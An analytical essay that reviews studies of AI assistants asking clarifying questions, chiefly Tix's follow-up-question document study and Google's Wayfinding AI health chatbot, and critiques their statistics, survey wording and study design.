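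The instructions also favoured assistants that ask, because they told participants to make a genuine effort, for example by answering the assistant's questions, and not to paste in all their notes at once. People therefore began with incomplete requests, had the missing details ready, and had agreed to supply them. Someone who has no notes, or who would rather skip the question, may find the same assistant tiresome. The study included no clear requests, so it could not measure how often the assistants asked needless questions. In a separate automatic test on questions about short stories, a version of CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions and about 28% of the clear ones. The original model did so on roughly 10% of the clear ones.

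Even so, these participants had to answer the questions themselves, unlike Darji and Lutellier's raters. The study is reasonable evidence that people who come prepared to answer can like an assistant that asks good questions, and lose no time using it.

### Models that recognise ambiguity and answer anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models fail to ask because they don't notice ambiguity. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. Ten models had to answer each question in one setting and say whether it was ambiguous in the other. The table shows results for four of the models without retrieved passages.

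| Model | Called an ambiguous question ambiguous | Called a clear question ambiguous | Asked for clarification when given an ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |

The last column supports the second half of the title. Every model asked for clarification on less than 5% of the ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant Wikipedia passages lowered the rate further for most of them. The evidence for the "knowing" is weaker, because GPT-4o labelled most of the ambiguous questions correctly but also called most of the clear ones ambiguous. An assistant that asked whenever GPT-4o reported ambiguity would bother people with clear requests nearly as often as it helped those with ambiguous ones.

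Like Zhang, Knox and Choi, Su and Cardie blame training that rewards whatever annotators rate as helpful, but they didn't test this by varying the training. Their prompt, which requested an answer, may also have discouraged questions, and the models are old by late-2026 standards. More recently, Wen and colleagues removed details from research requests and gave them to three research agents, one built on GPT-5.4. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, and in three of four conditions those reports lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents tend to notice the more serious gaps, where assumptions are riskier.

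Telling agents to ask more questions also has limits. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) instructed an agent that writes database queries to ask up to ten questions per request. On average, 4.8 of its questions addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were about things that weren't critical, and the user couldn't answer another 1.8.

### Burden as judged by readers

A count of questions treats a necessary one and a pointless one as equally costly. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a finer measure, in which each question costs

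1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A language model scores each question from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. Value is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. A question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value gets a penalty of 1.4 units, and the worst possible question gets a penalty of 3.

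Eight models worked on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Limits of one, two and three questions cut the total cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score, so the limits preserved only 49%, 71% and 80% of the gain from asking questions.

These results also give a break-even value, the counterpart of c = 0.4 in the worked example. Questions after the third added about 1.8 points out of 100 to the task score per unit of cost, so a user who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit is better off with a limit of three questions. This value also varies by model. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than 7 points per unit without a limit, and no other model gained more than 3.3.

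To check their measure against human judgement, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of simulated conversations. Each pair came from the same model on the same task, and the annotators didn't know which system produced each conversation or what its cost score was. They first chose the conversation that was more tiring overall, then the one with the more burdensome questions. In the 60 pairs where one conversation contained more questions, annotators found its questions more burdensome in 90.8% of their non-tied answers, but found the conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%.

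The other 60 pairs had equal numbers of questions and differed in cost by at least half a unit. Annotators found the higher-cost conversation more tiring in 75.0% of answers (95% interval 64.5% to 84.9%). The value score alone predicted their choice almost as well (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (56.7%). The instructions for judging question burden listed frequency, readability and justification, so agreement on that item is partly a result of the instructions. The judgement of overall tiredness is better evidence because it had no such prompt.

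Someone who reads a conversation without having to answer the agent's questions can judge whether it looks more tiring than another, and roughly why. These judgments are enough to reject an agent that keeps asking for information the customer has already given. They also suggest that developers should remove avoidable questions before they shorten necessary ones.

These ratings aren't enough to set c. Like any outside rater, the reader doesn't have to answer the questions, which for a real customer may mean stopping another task to find an order number. The reader may also overrate some burdens, since a question that an earlier message already answered looks foolish in a transcript, but the customer might only have to retype two words. Because the ratings are pairwise choices, they also don't show how much task success a person would give up to avoid the more tiring conversation, which is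 needed to calculate the break-even value. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues call their results impressions of transcripts, and suggest that future studies ask people who have used the agents about effort, fatigue and willingness to continue.

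## Documents written with and without follow-up questions

Bernadette Tix, a doctoral student at the University of Hawai'i, asked people to bring their own requests, whereas Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues' annotators read conversations that weren't about their own needs. Tix's participants answered an assistant's questions, then chose between a document written with their answers and one written without them. Tix ran a small pilot in January 2024 and a larger study that spring. The models are long out of date, but Tix published enough counts, prompts and comments for others to check the conclusions.

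### Three questions and two documents

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, describes the main study. A web program took each participant through these steps:

1. The participant requested a short document, such as a letter or memo, which could be one they needed or one they had made up.
2. A language model listed points that were unclear or deserved more thought, and turned the three most important into questions.
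3. The participant answered all three.
4. The model wrote one document from the request, questions and answers, and a second, the baseline, from the request alone.
5. The participant saw both side by side in random order. They chose which they preferred overall and which would be more useful as it stood, or expressed no preference.
6. Participants who wished to could revise either document with up to three further instructions, then choose again.

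In an example in the dissertation *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (2024), Tix requested a five-paragraph essay on the benefits of AI in the workplace. GPT-4 asked which kinds of AI to cover, which industry to focus on and who would read the essay. Tix answered that it should cover several kinds briefly, focus on a company's IT team and be written for an IT manager who knew something about AI but was no expert. The resulting essay was about server maintenance and support chatbots.

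Participants in this design answer the questions before they choose between the documents, so their choice shows which document they prefer but not whether the improvement was worth answering three questions. Some participants, including one who asked for a letter divorcing their cat, also had little at stake.

### A pilot with almost no difference

In the pilot reported in Tix and Binsted's *Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, eight people thought aloud while using an earlier version of the program as a researcher watched. They saw the two documents one after the other and rated each from 1 to 5. The document written with the person's answers averaged 4.46 for closeness to what the person had hoped for, against 4.08 for the baseline. The averages for usefulness were 3.77 and 3.69, and both documents averaged 4.31 for quality.

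Tix and Binsted summarise this by saying that about half of users preferred the baseline. The pilot had no preference question, so that summary must be based on the ratings or on participants' comments. Several participants said they would have scored the first document lower if they had already seen the second. Most ratings fell between 3 and 5, which made it hard to distinguish between two decent documents.

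Documents written with participants' answers often repeated their phrases word for word, while those written without follow-up questions sometimes added an idea that the participant hadn't thought of. Participants also saw little point in being asked for details such as the name of their organisation, since they could fill those in later.

### Everything changed at once

Tix redesigned both the program and the study before running it again.

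| Feature | Pilot | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Researcher watched, participants thought aloud | Anonymous and online, with no observer |
| Participants | 8, from a social media advertisement | 65, from Facebook, Reddit and two university classes |
| Length of request | One or two sentences | No stated limit |
| Display | One document at a time | Side by side |
| Judgement | Three separate ratings, including closeness to what the person had hoped for | Two pairwise choices, on preference and usefulness |
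| Revision | None | Up to three instructions per document |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini Pro, at random |
| Purpose of questions | To fill gaps and resolve ambiguity | Also to provoke thought and offer tips |
| Instruction for the version with answers | Take the answers into account | Also add "creative original insights" |
| Format of the exchange sent to the model | One block of text | Separate conversational turns |
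| General instruction to the model | A short description of its job | A longer one for the version with answers than for the baseline |
| Exit survey | Four statements, after every pair of documents | Five statements, once per person |
| Written comments | At the end | At six points |

Tix also screened out people who were under 18 or not fluent in English, revised the consent form, made it easier to request a second document and fixed an unreliable database connection.

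In the main study, 41 of 71 comparisons favoured the version with answers, 25 favoured the baseline and 5 favoured neither. The more thought-provoking questions may explain the difference from the pilot, since people in both studies said they valued such questions. But the switch from ratings to a direct choice could have produced the difference without any improvement in the documents. The pilot's participants had already rated the version with answers a little higher for closeness, and a direct choice might have turned that into a majority. The new models could also have contributed, because the preference was strongest with GPT-4 and weakest with GPT-3.5, the only model in both studies. And with eight people in the pilot, chance alone could account for much of the gap. Tix didn't vary the changes separately, for example by running the new questions with the old document instruction, so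 it can't show which one mattered.

The request for creative insights also confounds the comparison in the main study, because the model received it only when writing the version with answers. Tix added the request because pilot participants had found that version less original than the baseline. Participants in the main study who preferred the version with answers may have liked the added ideas and cared little about the answers. The request may also have made that version less appealing, since some participants found the document too long, so its net effect on the result is unknown.

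### Testing a pairwise preference

Could 41 against 25 be luck? The usual check is a binomial test. Suppose people have no preference on the whole, so that each comparison is like tossing a fair coin. The probability that exactly k of n comparisons favour one version is then

P(k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. If 8 of 10 people prefer one version, the test adds the probabilities of 8, 9 and 10, which gives (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 0.055. That is the one-sided p-value. A split of 8 to 2 in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value doubles it to 0.109. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

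The test allows only two outcomes, so Tix split the "no preference" answers evenly between the versions, discarding one if the number was odd. This gives 43 of 70 for overall preference. The last column below is a recalculation with an exact two-sided test and doesn't come from Tix.

| Question | With answers / baseline / neither | After splitting ties | Tix's p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
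| Preferred overall | 41 / 25 / 5 | 43 of 70 | 0.028 | 0.072 |
| More useful as it stood | 40 / 22 / 9 | 44 of 70 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Preferred overall, after revision | 18 / 13 / 5 | 20 of 35 | 0.155 | 0.50 |
| More useful, after revision | 13 / 12 / 11 | 18 of 35 | 0.368 | 1.00 |

Tix's p-values are one-sided and somewhat lower than the exact one-sided values, which are 0.036 and 0.021 in the first two rows. In the last two rows, Tix's figures match the probability of a result more extreme than the one observed, but a p-value must also include the probability of the observed result.

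A one-sided test is defensible when the researcher would treat a result in the other direction the same as no difference. That condition wasn't met here, because a majority for the baseline would have been worth reporting as evidence that the questions did harm. Such a majority was a real possibility, since about half preferred the baseline in the pilot.

With the two-sided test, the usefulness result is just significant at the conventional 0.05 level, but the overall preference result is not (p = 0.07). Tix wrote in the dissertation that the usefulness question was irrelevant to the study's aims and that only overall preference should have been included. A p-value of 0.07 is still some evidence of a preference, and the best estimate is that about 61% preferred the version with answers. The 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 72%, so the data are consistent with anything from no preference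 to a large one.

### What to do with ties

Tix also regretted allowing people to express no preference, because ties make the test less sensitive. How the ties are counted matters little here, since dropping them all gives two-sided p-values of 0.064 and 0.030, close to those from splitting them.

Researchers in other fields still disagree about whether to let people declare a tie. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), on listening tests, notes that offering this option departs from the international standard for paired comparisons but tends to give more precise results. The option also separates people who can't choose from people who disagree with one another. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that people may choose a tie even when a small difference exists, which makes the estimated difference too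 small.

The no-preference option seems worth keeping in a study like Tix's, though some people without a real preference will still choose one of the two documents. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, point out that many people state a preference between identical samples even when they are free not to. Some of the 66 firm choices in Tix's study may therefore not reflect a difference that mattered.

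Food researchers have a way to measure how far a preference test itself pushes people to choose. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues included pairs of supposedly identical crisps, juices and cookies among the real pairs. Tix could have shown some participants two baseline documents from the same request. The share who still stated a preference would have indicated how readily people choose when neither document uses their answers.

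### How many comparisons are enough

A test can also miss a preference that exists. Its power is the probability that it detects a true preference of a given size. For a true share p, a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. If 60% of people truly prefer the version with answers, the formula gives 194 comparisons. It gives 47 if the true share is 70% and 783 if it is 55%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a simpler approximation. For a 60% preference, it gives 196 comparisons, or 263 with 90% power.

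Tix had 71 comparisons, but six involved a participant's second document, so slightly fewer were independent. With 70 comparisons, at least 44 (63%) would have to favour one version for the result to be significant. If the true preference were 60%, the chance of reaching that threshold would be only a little over a third, and the sample would have to exaggerate the preference to do so. This is a good reason to distrust the exact size of any effect from a study this small.

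A larger study can estimate a similar percentage much more precisely. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers preferred an AI-written paragraph to their own in 63.0% of 4,503 cases. If those cases were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 11 for Tix's 61%.

### When people could revise

People chose to revise one or both documents in 36 of the 71 comparisons. After revising, they preferred the version written with answers to follow-up questions in 18, the baseline in 13 and neither in 5. Tix reports that the preference for the version with answers was significant before revision but not afterwards. Tix takes this, the narrower margin and several comments as a sign that revision made the documents more similar.

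The loss of significance is poor evidence for that. The sample had halved to 35 comparisons, so even if the same 61% had favoured the version with answers, the result would not have been significant (21 or 22 of 35, two-sided p = 0.31 or 0.18). The observed share, 57%, has a 95% interval of about 41% to 72%, which easily includes the earlier figure. Lee argues that an inconclusive result in a human preference test often means there were too few judgements and shouldn't be read as showing that two systems are equal.

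Participants also chose whether to revise, and that choice varied with age. Those aged 40 or over revised only 2 of their 16 documents, while those under 40 revised 34 of 55. Before revision, older participants had been more likely to prefer the version with answers, so the later figures underrepresent people who favored it. A fair test would compare preferences for the same 36 documents before and after revision, but Tix did not publish those pairs.

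Revision also changed the baseline. Everyone had read the three questions by then and could type the same details into their revision instructions, so a revised baseline is partly a document written with answers to those questions. Tix acknowledges this but saw no way around it, since showing each person only one document would have meant returning to separate ratings. Assigning revision at random would at least have removed the self-selection.

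The two kinds of document probably did converge somewhat. On usefulness, "no preference" rose from 9 of 71 to 11 of 36, and the remaining choices split 13 to 12. If people can usually get an equally good document by sending another message or two, the questions mostly just save those messages. One participant said that revising without questions usually took much longer, but Tix didn't time the two routes, so there is no measured gain to compare with that impression.

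GPT-4 was the exception, as the preference for its version with answers remained significant after revision (p = 0.048). Tix concludes that stronger models make better use of people's answers. That may be right, but the 36 revised comparisons were split among three models, an average of 12 each. If this p-value is one-sided like the others, the two-sided value is about 0.10. The GPT-4 result is also the best of several that Tix checked.

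### Recognising one's own answers

Nobody told participants which document had used their answers, but many could probably tell. In Tix's own example, the essay's introduction describes its intended readers as familiar with AI but not experts, almost exactly as Tix had typed. Several participants complained that the baseline ignored what they had told the program. Participants had also read a consent form saying that the project was about whether AI produces better output by asking clarifying questions. Together, these clues could easily have produced a demand effect.

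People who recognise their own answers in a document may have good reason to prefer it. A letter that mentions the date of the meeting is better than one that doesn't, and its author ought to notice. But people may also favour a document because they worked on it and want to see the work rewarded. Someone who has just spent five minutes answering questions may resent a draft that ignores the answers, even if it would do the job equally well.

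Experiments on writing with AI suggest how this could happen. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who wrote longer prompts felt more strongly that the resulting story was theirs. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) then discouraged short prompts by making participants hold down a button or keep moving a slider to submit them. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership of the stories, but also reported more effort and frustration.

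Follow-up questions also make people write more, so they may increase attachment to the document that contains the answers. This is a plausible but untested explanation for Tix's result. A second experiment by Joshi and Vogel, with 30 participants, gives reason to doubt it. They added AI-generated suggestions for expanding the prompt, which is closer to what Tix's program did. Prompts grew longer still, but ownership did not rise further. Feeling ownership of a story is also different from preferring one business letter to another.

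A researcher could test whether participants favour documents that contain their own answers by having someone else with the same need choose between the documents. One of Tix's participants, for example, wanted a letter asking parents to join the board of a school robotics club. One organiser of the club could answer the questions and another could choose between the letters. The second organiser would know what the letter had to achieve but would have no answers of their own to look for.

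### What the exit survey asked

Tix's figures on willingness to answer questions look much stronger than the document choices. Of the 65 people who completed the exit survey, 55 (84.6%, printed in the paper as 84%) agreed that they would answer follow-up questions from an AI "if answering questions led to better results". Even a person who thinks such questions almost never help can agree with this, because it applies only when they do. The statement also doesn't specify how much effort answering would take, so it covers one quick question as well as twenty slow ones.

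The figure therefore doesn't mean that 84% of people want an assistant that asks questions. If "better results" means a document that the person preferred, follow-up questions led to better results in only 41 of the 71 comparisons. A more informative survey item would describe a specific trade, such as answering three questions and typing for two minutes to get a draft that needs one fewer correction, and would vary the terms between participants.

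The wording of other statements pushed people towards an answer. About 64% agreed that the AI seemed more engaged with their problem "because it asked follow-up questions", but they couldn't agree that it seemed more engaged without also agreeing that the questions were the reason. It would be more neutral to ask people how engaged the assistant seemed, and compare the answers with those of people whose assistant had asked nothing.

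One statement was slanted the other way, describing it as annoying to answer questions "even though I had already explained what I wanted". About 60% disagreed even though the wording encouraged agreement, which is better evidence of tolerance than the 84%. Still, roughly two in five were neutral or annoyed. The pilot adds little here because its printed average for annoyance is 0.54, below the scale's supposed minimum of 1.

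About three quarters of participants agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways. Their written comments support this. One participant said the questions would be valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself". Comparing the documents would not show this benefit, because participants could use the new ideas in either one.

Still, people can be wrong about why they like something. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people 750 pairs of imagined emails and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI help with. When asked afterwards what had mattered, participants ranked urgency first on average, just ahead of the effort of writing, but their choices followed effort and had almost no relation to urgency. Tix's participants may also have enjoyed the questions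 for reasons other than those they gave.

The survey also missed everyone who gave up. Of the 89 requests that people entered, 14 ended before the study was complete. Tix does not report at which step those people left. Some may have closed the page on seeing the three questions, and their opinions would have been especially relevant.

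## A health chatbot that people tried on their own questions

Google Research asked people to bring a real health question of their own, whereas Tix's participants could invent their requests. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, interviewed 33 people in three rounds and then ran a randomised comparison with 130 more. They compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with their "Wayfinding AI", a version of the model that they tuned to ask about a person's circumstances. People liked the Wayfinding AI better in several respects, but whether they found it more efficient depended on how the researchers asked.

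### Eight of ten preferred to wait

In each one-hour interview, a participant described their question and tried two prototype chatbots in random order, while a researcher asked what they expected and why they typed what they did. All ten people in the first round wanted to know what was causing their symptoms. One prototype listed possible causes immediately and put its questions underneath. The other asked questions for at least four turns before it offered any causes. When a user wrote that their eyes watered while they watched television in the dark, it asked whether the eyes felt gritty, whether this happened at other times, whether the user blinked less than usual and whether they wore contact lenses. It then suggested dry eye.

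Eight of the ten preferred the prototype that made them wait for an answer. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor. Another said that working out how much information to give was "one of my main issues", and that this prototype removed the problem. With only ten people, the split is suggestive but not statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.11). Both prototypes asked clarifying questions, and the choice was about when to get an answer, so the result doesn't show that these people would prefer an assistant that asks questions over one that doesn't.

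The team then dropped the delay, and every later version answered immediately and asked its questions alongside the answer. They made this change because many participants had also wanted advice on managing a condition, where questions about symptoms help less. The assistant in the randomised comparison therefore didn't delay its answers, although eight of ten people had preferred the delay.

### Questions that nobody noticed

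The second round compared a version that asked clarifying questions with the ordinary model, and included people who wanted to know about treatments or known conditions. Only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's questions. In the first round, nine of ten had answered at least one question, even from the prototype that gave its answer immediately.

People mostly carried on with questions of their own instead of answering the chatbot's. One asked about the best diet for a healthy scalp, then asked whether lack of sleep causes vitamin deficiencies. When the researchers asked why, participants said they hadn't always noticed the chatbot's questions or hadn't thought them essential. One took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The replies were long, with questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle, and people skimmed them, though they also said they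 valued long, thorough replies. The wider range of topics may also account for part of the drop, since a person asking about diet has less reason to report symptoms.

Six participants preferred the clarifying version, three preferred the ordinary model and one had no preference. This reading is likely but not certain, because Sayres and colleagues mix up their labels for the two assistants in this passage. If this reading is right, at least five of the six who preferred the clarifying version had not directly answered its questions. They must have liked something else about it, or liked seeing the questions without using them. Researchers who don't check whether people reply can easily attribute a preference to clarifying questions when it has another cause.

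In the third round, the team put the questions in a consistent place and tried two layouts with twelve people. One was an ordinary chat column, and the other kept the conversation and the questions on the left and showed the answer on the right. Six people preferred the two columns, four preferred the single column, and one had no preference. One of those four said that you ask a question and "then you want the answer down below". Everyone wanted the answer visible from the start, and some people who had to click a button to open it didn't realise they could.

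The team chose a two-column layout that always shows the answer. In *Towards better health conversations*, a blog post about the project, Schaekermann and Sayres (2025) explain that they wanted to keep people from missing questions inside longer answers. The interviews provide little evidence that people prefer this layout.

### Six ratings and a direct comparison

For the randomised comparison, the survey company Qualtrics recruited 130 people in the United States. They were at least 21, did not work in health care and had a health question. The study excluded questions about mental health. About 61% had a degree, and 15% had never used an AI chatbot.

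Each person discussed their question with both assistants in random order, spending at least three minutes with each. At every turn, the Wayfinding AI asked up to three questions and gave its best answer based on the information so far. Its first reply contained a clarifying question in 87.7% of the conversations that participants shared with the researchers, compared with 8.0% for ordinary Gemini. Sayres and colleagues also report a figure of 96%, which includes open-ended questions, such as what the person hoped to achieve.

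After each conversation, participants rated their satisfaction with six qualities of the assistant they had just used. At the end, they compared the two assistants on a scale from −2 for ordinary Gemini to +2 for the Wayfinding AI.

| Quality | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Relevance of the questions asked | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
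| Tailoring to the person's situation | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Understanding of the person's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Efficiency in getting useful information | Wayfinding AI higher | Neutral |
| Ease of use | No significant difference | Neutral |
| Help in achieving the goal | Not among the six ratings | Neutral |
| Which assistant to use for a future topic | Not among the six ratings | Neutral |

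The two methods gave consistent results on five of the six qualities they both measured. On efficiency, the same 130 people rated the Wayfinding AI higher but did not prefer it when they compared the two AIs.

### Why the answers on efficiency differ

People can rank options differently when they see them together than when they see them one at a time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which people set a salary for a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the one with more experience ($33,200 against $31,200). When each person saw only one candidate, the one with better grades got higher offers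 ($32,700 against $26,800).

Hsee and colleagues argue that a grade is easy to judge by itself, while few people know whether 70 programs is a lot. When people can compare, the number of programs becomes easier to judge and so counts for more.

Conversation length may work like the number of programs. Someone who has just finished five turns with an assistant knows whether they learned something useful, but not whether another assistant would have needed only three. They may therefore rate its efficiency mainly by how useful it was. After using both, they can also consider the extra typing, and the Wayfinding AI's advantage shrinks.

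This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it cleanly. Everyone had already used one assistant when they rated the second, and Hsee and colleagues note that people judging options in turn may recall the earlier one and compare. Sayres and colleagues could check the explanation by using only each person's first rating, which would give two groups of about 65 people who had not yet used the other assistant. If the explanation is right, the gap in efficiency ratings should be widest in these first ratings.

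The rating scale could also produce the disagreement, even if everyone answers consistently. Suppose that 45 of the 130 people score the Wayfinding AI higher on efficiency, 20 score ordinary Gemini higher and 65 give both the top score. Sayres and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which in its usual form leaves out people who score both the same, so the Wayfinding AI comes out clearly ahead. In the direct comparison, those 65 people can express a preference that they couldn't show on the rating scale. If 40 of them choose ordinary Gemini because it was quicker, 25 choose the Wayfinding AI, and everyone else chooses the one they scored higher, the Wayfinding AI leads by only 70 to 60, which is close to neutral.

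The two results may not differ reliably. Sayres and colleagues used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of items, and the direct comparison had more items. With eight items, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.006. In a simple choice between two assistants, about 63% of 130 people would have to choose the same one to reach it. So "neutral" is compatible with a modest majority for either assistant, and very similar opinions can produce one significant result and one that is not significant.

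### Which claim each result supports

The separate ratings support the claim that people were more satisfied with how efficiently the Wayfinding AI gave them useful information. These ratings matter to a company that plans to replace one assistant with the other, because its users will never compare the two. The direct comparison matters more if users can switch between assistants, and it doesn't support the claim that they would choose the Wayfinding AI for its efficiency. Neither result measures time saved.

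Sayres and colleagues blur this distinction in their list of contributions, where they write that people significantly preferred the Wayfinding AI on efficiency. Schaekermann and Sayres have somewhat better support for saying that the questions helped "without introducing undue friction", since ease of use did not differ significantly, though that doesn't prove the two assistants were equally easy to use.

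In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), Sunstein asks whether either way of judging is reliable, and concludes that the experiments don't settle it. A direct comparison can reveal a drawback that people had overlooked, but it can also make them focus on a difference that would never bother them in ordinary use. It seems best to report both kinds of judgment and say which one a claim is based on.

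The neutral answer about future use is harder to reconcile with the paper's general conclusion that people prefer this kind of assistant. Participants found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, more relevant and better at understanding them, yet as a group they did not clearly want it next time. Perhaps the effort of answering its questions cancelled out the benefits. The item also asked about "a future topic", and someone who liked being questioned about an unexplained pain may expect their next topic to need fewer questions, as looking up a vaccine might. In the second round of interviews, people who preferred the ordinary model tended to say they needed less narrowing down. Sayres and colleagues do not break down preferences in the randomised comparison by type of question, so they can't show whether people with symptoms wanted the Wayfinding AI again and others didn't.

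Even a clear answer would have been only a prediction of what people would do. Some people who say they would use an assistant again may never open it, and those who state no preference may end up using whichever one their phone offers.

### Longer conversations about symptoms

Participants shared 119 conversations with the Wayfinding AI and 112 with ordinary Gemini. Conversations with the Wayfinding AI were longer on average, but only when people wanted to know what was causing a symptom.

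| What the person asked about | Turns with Wayfinding AI | Turns with ordinary Gemini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 4.51 | 3.69 | 0.025 |
| Cause of symptoms | 4.96 | 3.29 | 0.0009 |
| Other topics | 3.43 | 4.44 | 0.105 |

Conversations with the Wayfinding AI were 1.7 turns longer for symptoms and 1.0 turn shorter for other topics. Chance could explain the decrease for other topics, but it could not easily explain the 2.7-turn difference between the two effects, which has a margin of error of about 1.4 turns if the conversations are treated as independent.

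A language model sorted the conversations by topic, and some of its labels are doubtful. It classed 71% of the conversations with the Wayfinding AI as being about the cause of symptoms, but only 65% of those with ordinary Gemini, even though participants were supposed to discuss the same concern with both. Some participants may have shared only one conversation, or the Wayfinding AI's questions about symptoms may have influenced the classification.

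A longer conversation isn't good or bad in itself. People spent many of their turns with the Wayfinding AI giving details it had asked for, while with ordinary Gemini they more often asked for more information, changed the subject or stopped. An extra turn might mean someone was interested, or that the assistant still hadn't given them what they needed. The three-minute minimum may also have kept some people talking after they had their answer.

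The mix of topics affects the average too. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot found that nearly one in five involved assessing personal symptoms or discussing a condition. If a fifth of conversations were about the cause of symptoms, the overall averages, based on the table, would be 3.7 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 4.2 with ordinary Gemini, the reverse of the published result. This is only an illustration, because the categories don't match exactly and the figures for other topics are imprecise. Still, people looking for the cause of a symptom probably have the most to gain from clarifying questions, and they were much more common in the Wayfinding AI study than in everyday use.

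### The layout changed as well

Ordinary Gemini appeared in a single column and the Wayfinding AI in two. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect the combined effect of the layout and the questions. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to test each assistant in each layout.

The layout could have affected the results in either direction. It made the questions easier to notice, which should have helped the Wayfinding AI. Schaekermann and Sayres treat it as a handicap, and say that people preferred the assistant "despite its less-familiar two-column interface". But an unfamiliar design can also look like an improvement. In the novelty experiment by Ma and colleagues, the two chatbots were identical, yet people rated the one they preferred up to 11.6% higher.

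Sayres and colleagues call their comparison blinded, but this kind of blinding hides only a system's name. Participants could see that one assistant had a second column and kept asking about their health, so a demand effect was still possible.

A later trial from Google avoided the problem with the layout. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to one of three assistants that helped them prepare for a doctor's appointment. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same interface, and differed only in their hidden instructions. The control had instructions to respond as it normally would. The other two gathered information about the visit, explained what to expect and helped the person list questions for the doctor.

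Among survey respondents, 76.6% of those who used the two guided assistants said they were likely to use the tool again, compared with 65.8% of the control group. They were also more likely to feel prepared (73.8% against 57.0%) and satisfied (74.0% against 62.0%). So people can rate the same model more highly without a new layout. The difference in intended reuse was less certain than the other two because it was no longer significant after adjusting for differences between participants and between their conversations.

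This trial still doesn't isolate the effect of clarifying questions, because the guided assistants were also instructed to be supportive, explain medical terms and suggest topics. It also doesn't overturn the neutral answer about future use in the Wayfinding study. Each person in the trial rated only the kind of assistant they were assigned, so nobody had to choose between a guided assistant and the control.

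### What users can judge

Sayres and colleagues defend their reliance on users' opinions. Most tests of medical AI use exam questions or score a single reply, as if users always knew which facts to provide. Sayres and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given the full text. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, accuracy fell by more than half, to the level of people working without a model. Outside raters and automatic scores may also miss what matters to the person who asked.

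*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a typical test of how urgently a patient needs care, in which the model has to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask for more information. Such a test can't measure the benefit of asking clarifying questions. But the paper also warns against assuming that more natural conversation will fix a model's errors in judging urgency.

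Users' opinions can't show whether an assistant's medical information was correct, and the Wayfinding study didn't measure accuracy or effects on health. It also didn't test whether people who were happier with an assistant checked its answers less.

A conversation from the first round of interviews shows why accuracy needs its own measurement. The participant asked only for the normal range of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. In response to the assistant's questions, they said that their count had been 642,000, well above normal, and that they took hydroxyurea, a drug that can lower it. A simple answer to the original request would have missed both facts. But the assistant then confused the order of two test results and warned that the count was rising despite the drug. The participant had to correct it, explaining that the count had fallen from 642,000 to 425,000. Someone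 who missed this mistake could have rated the conversation as relevant and well tailored, yet left it worried about a rise that hadn't happened.

Google Research's blog post *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the Wayfinding AI as an agent that "helps people find better information". People found it more helpful, but nobody checked whether the information was better.

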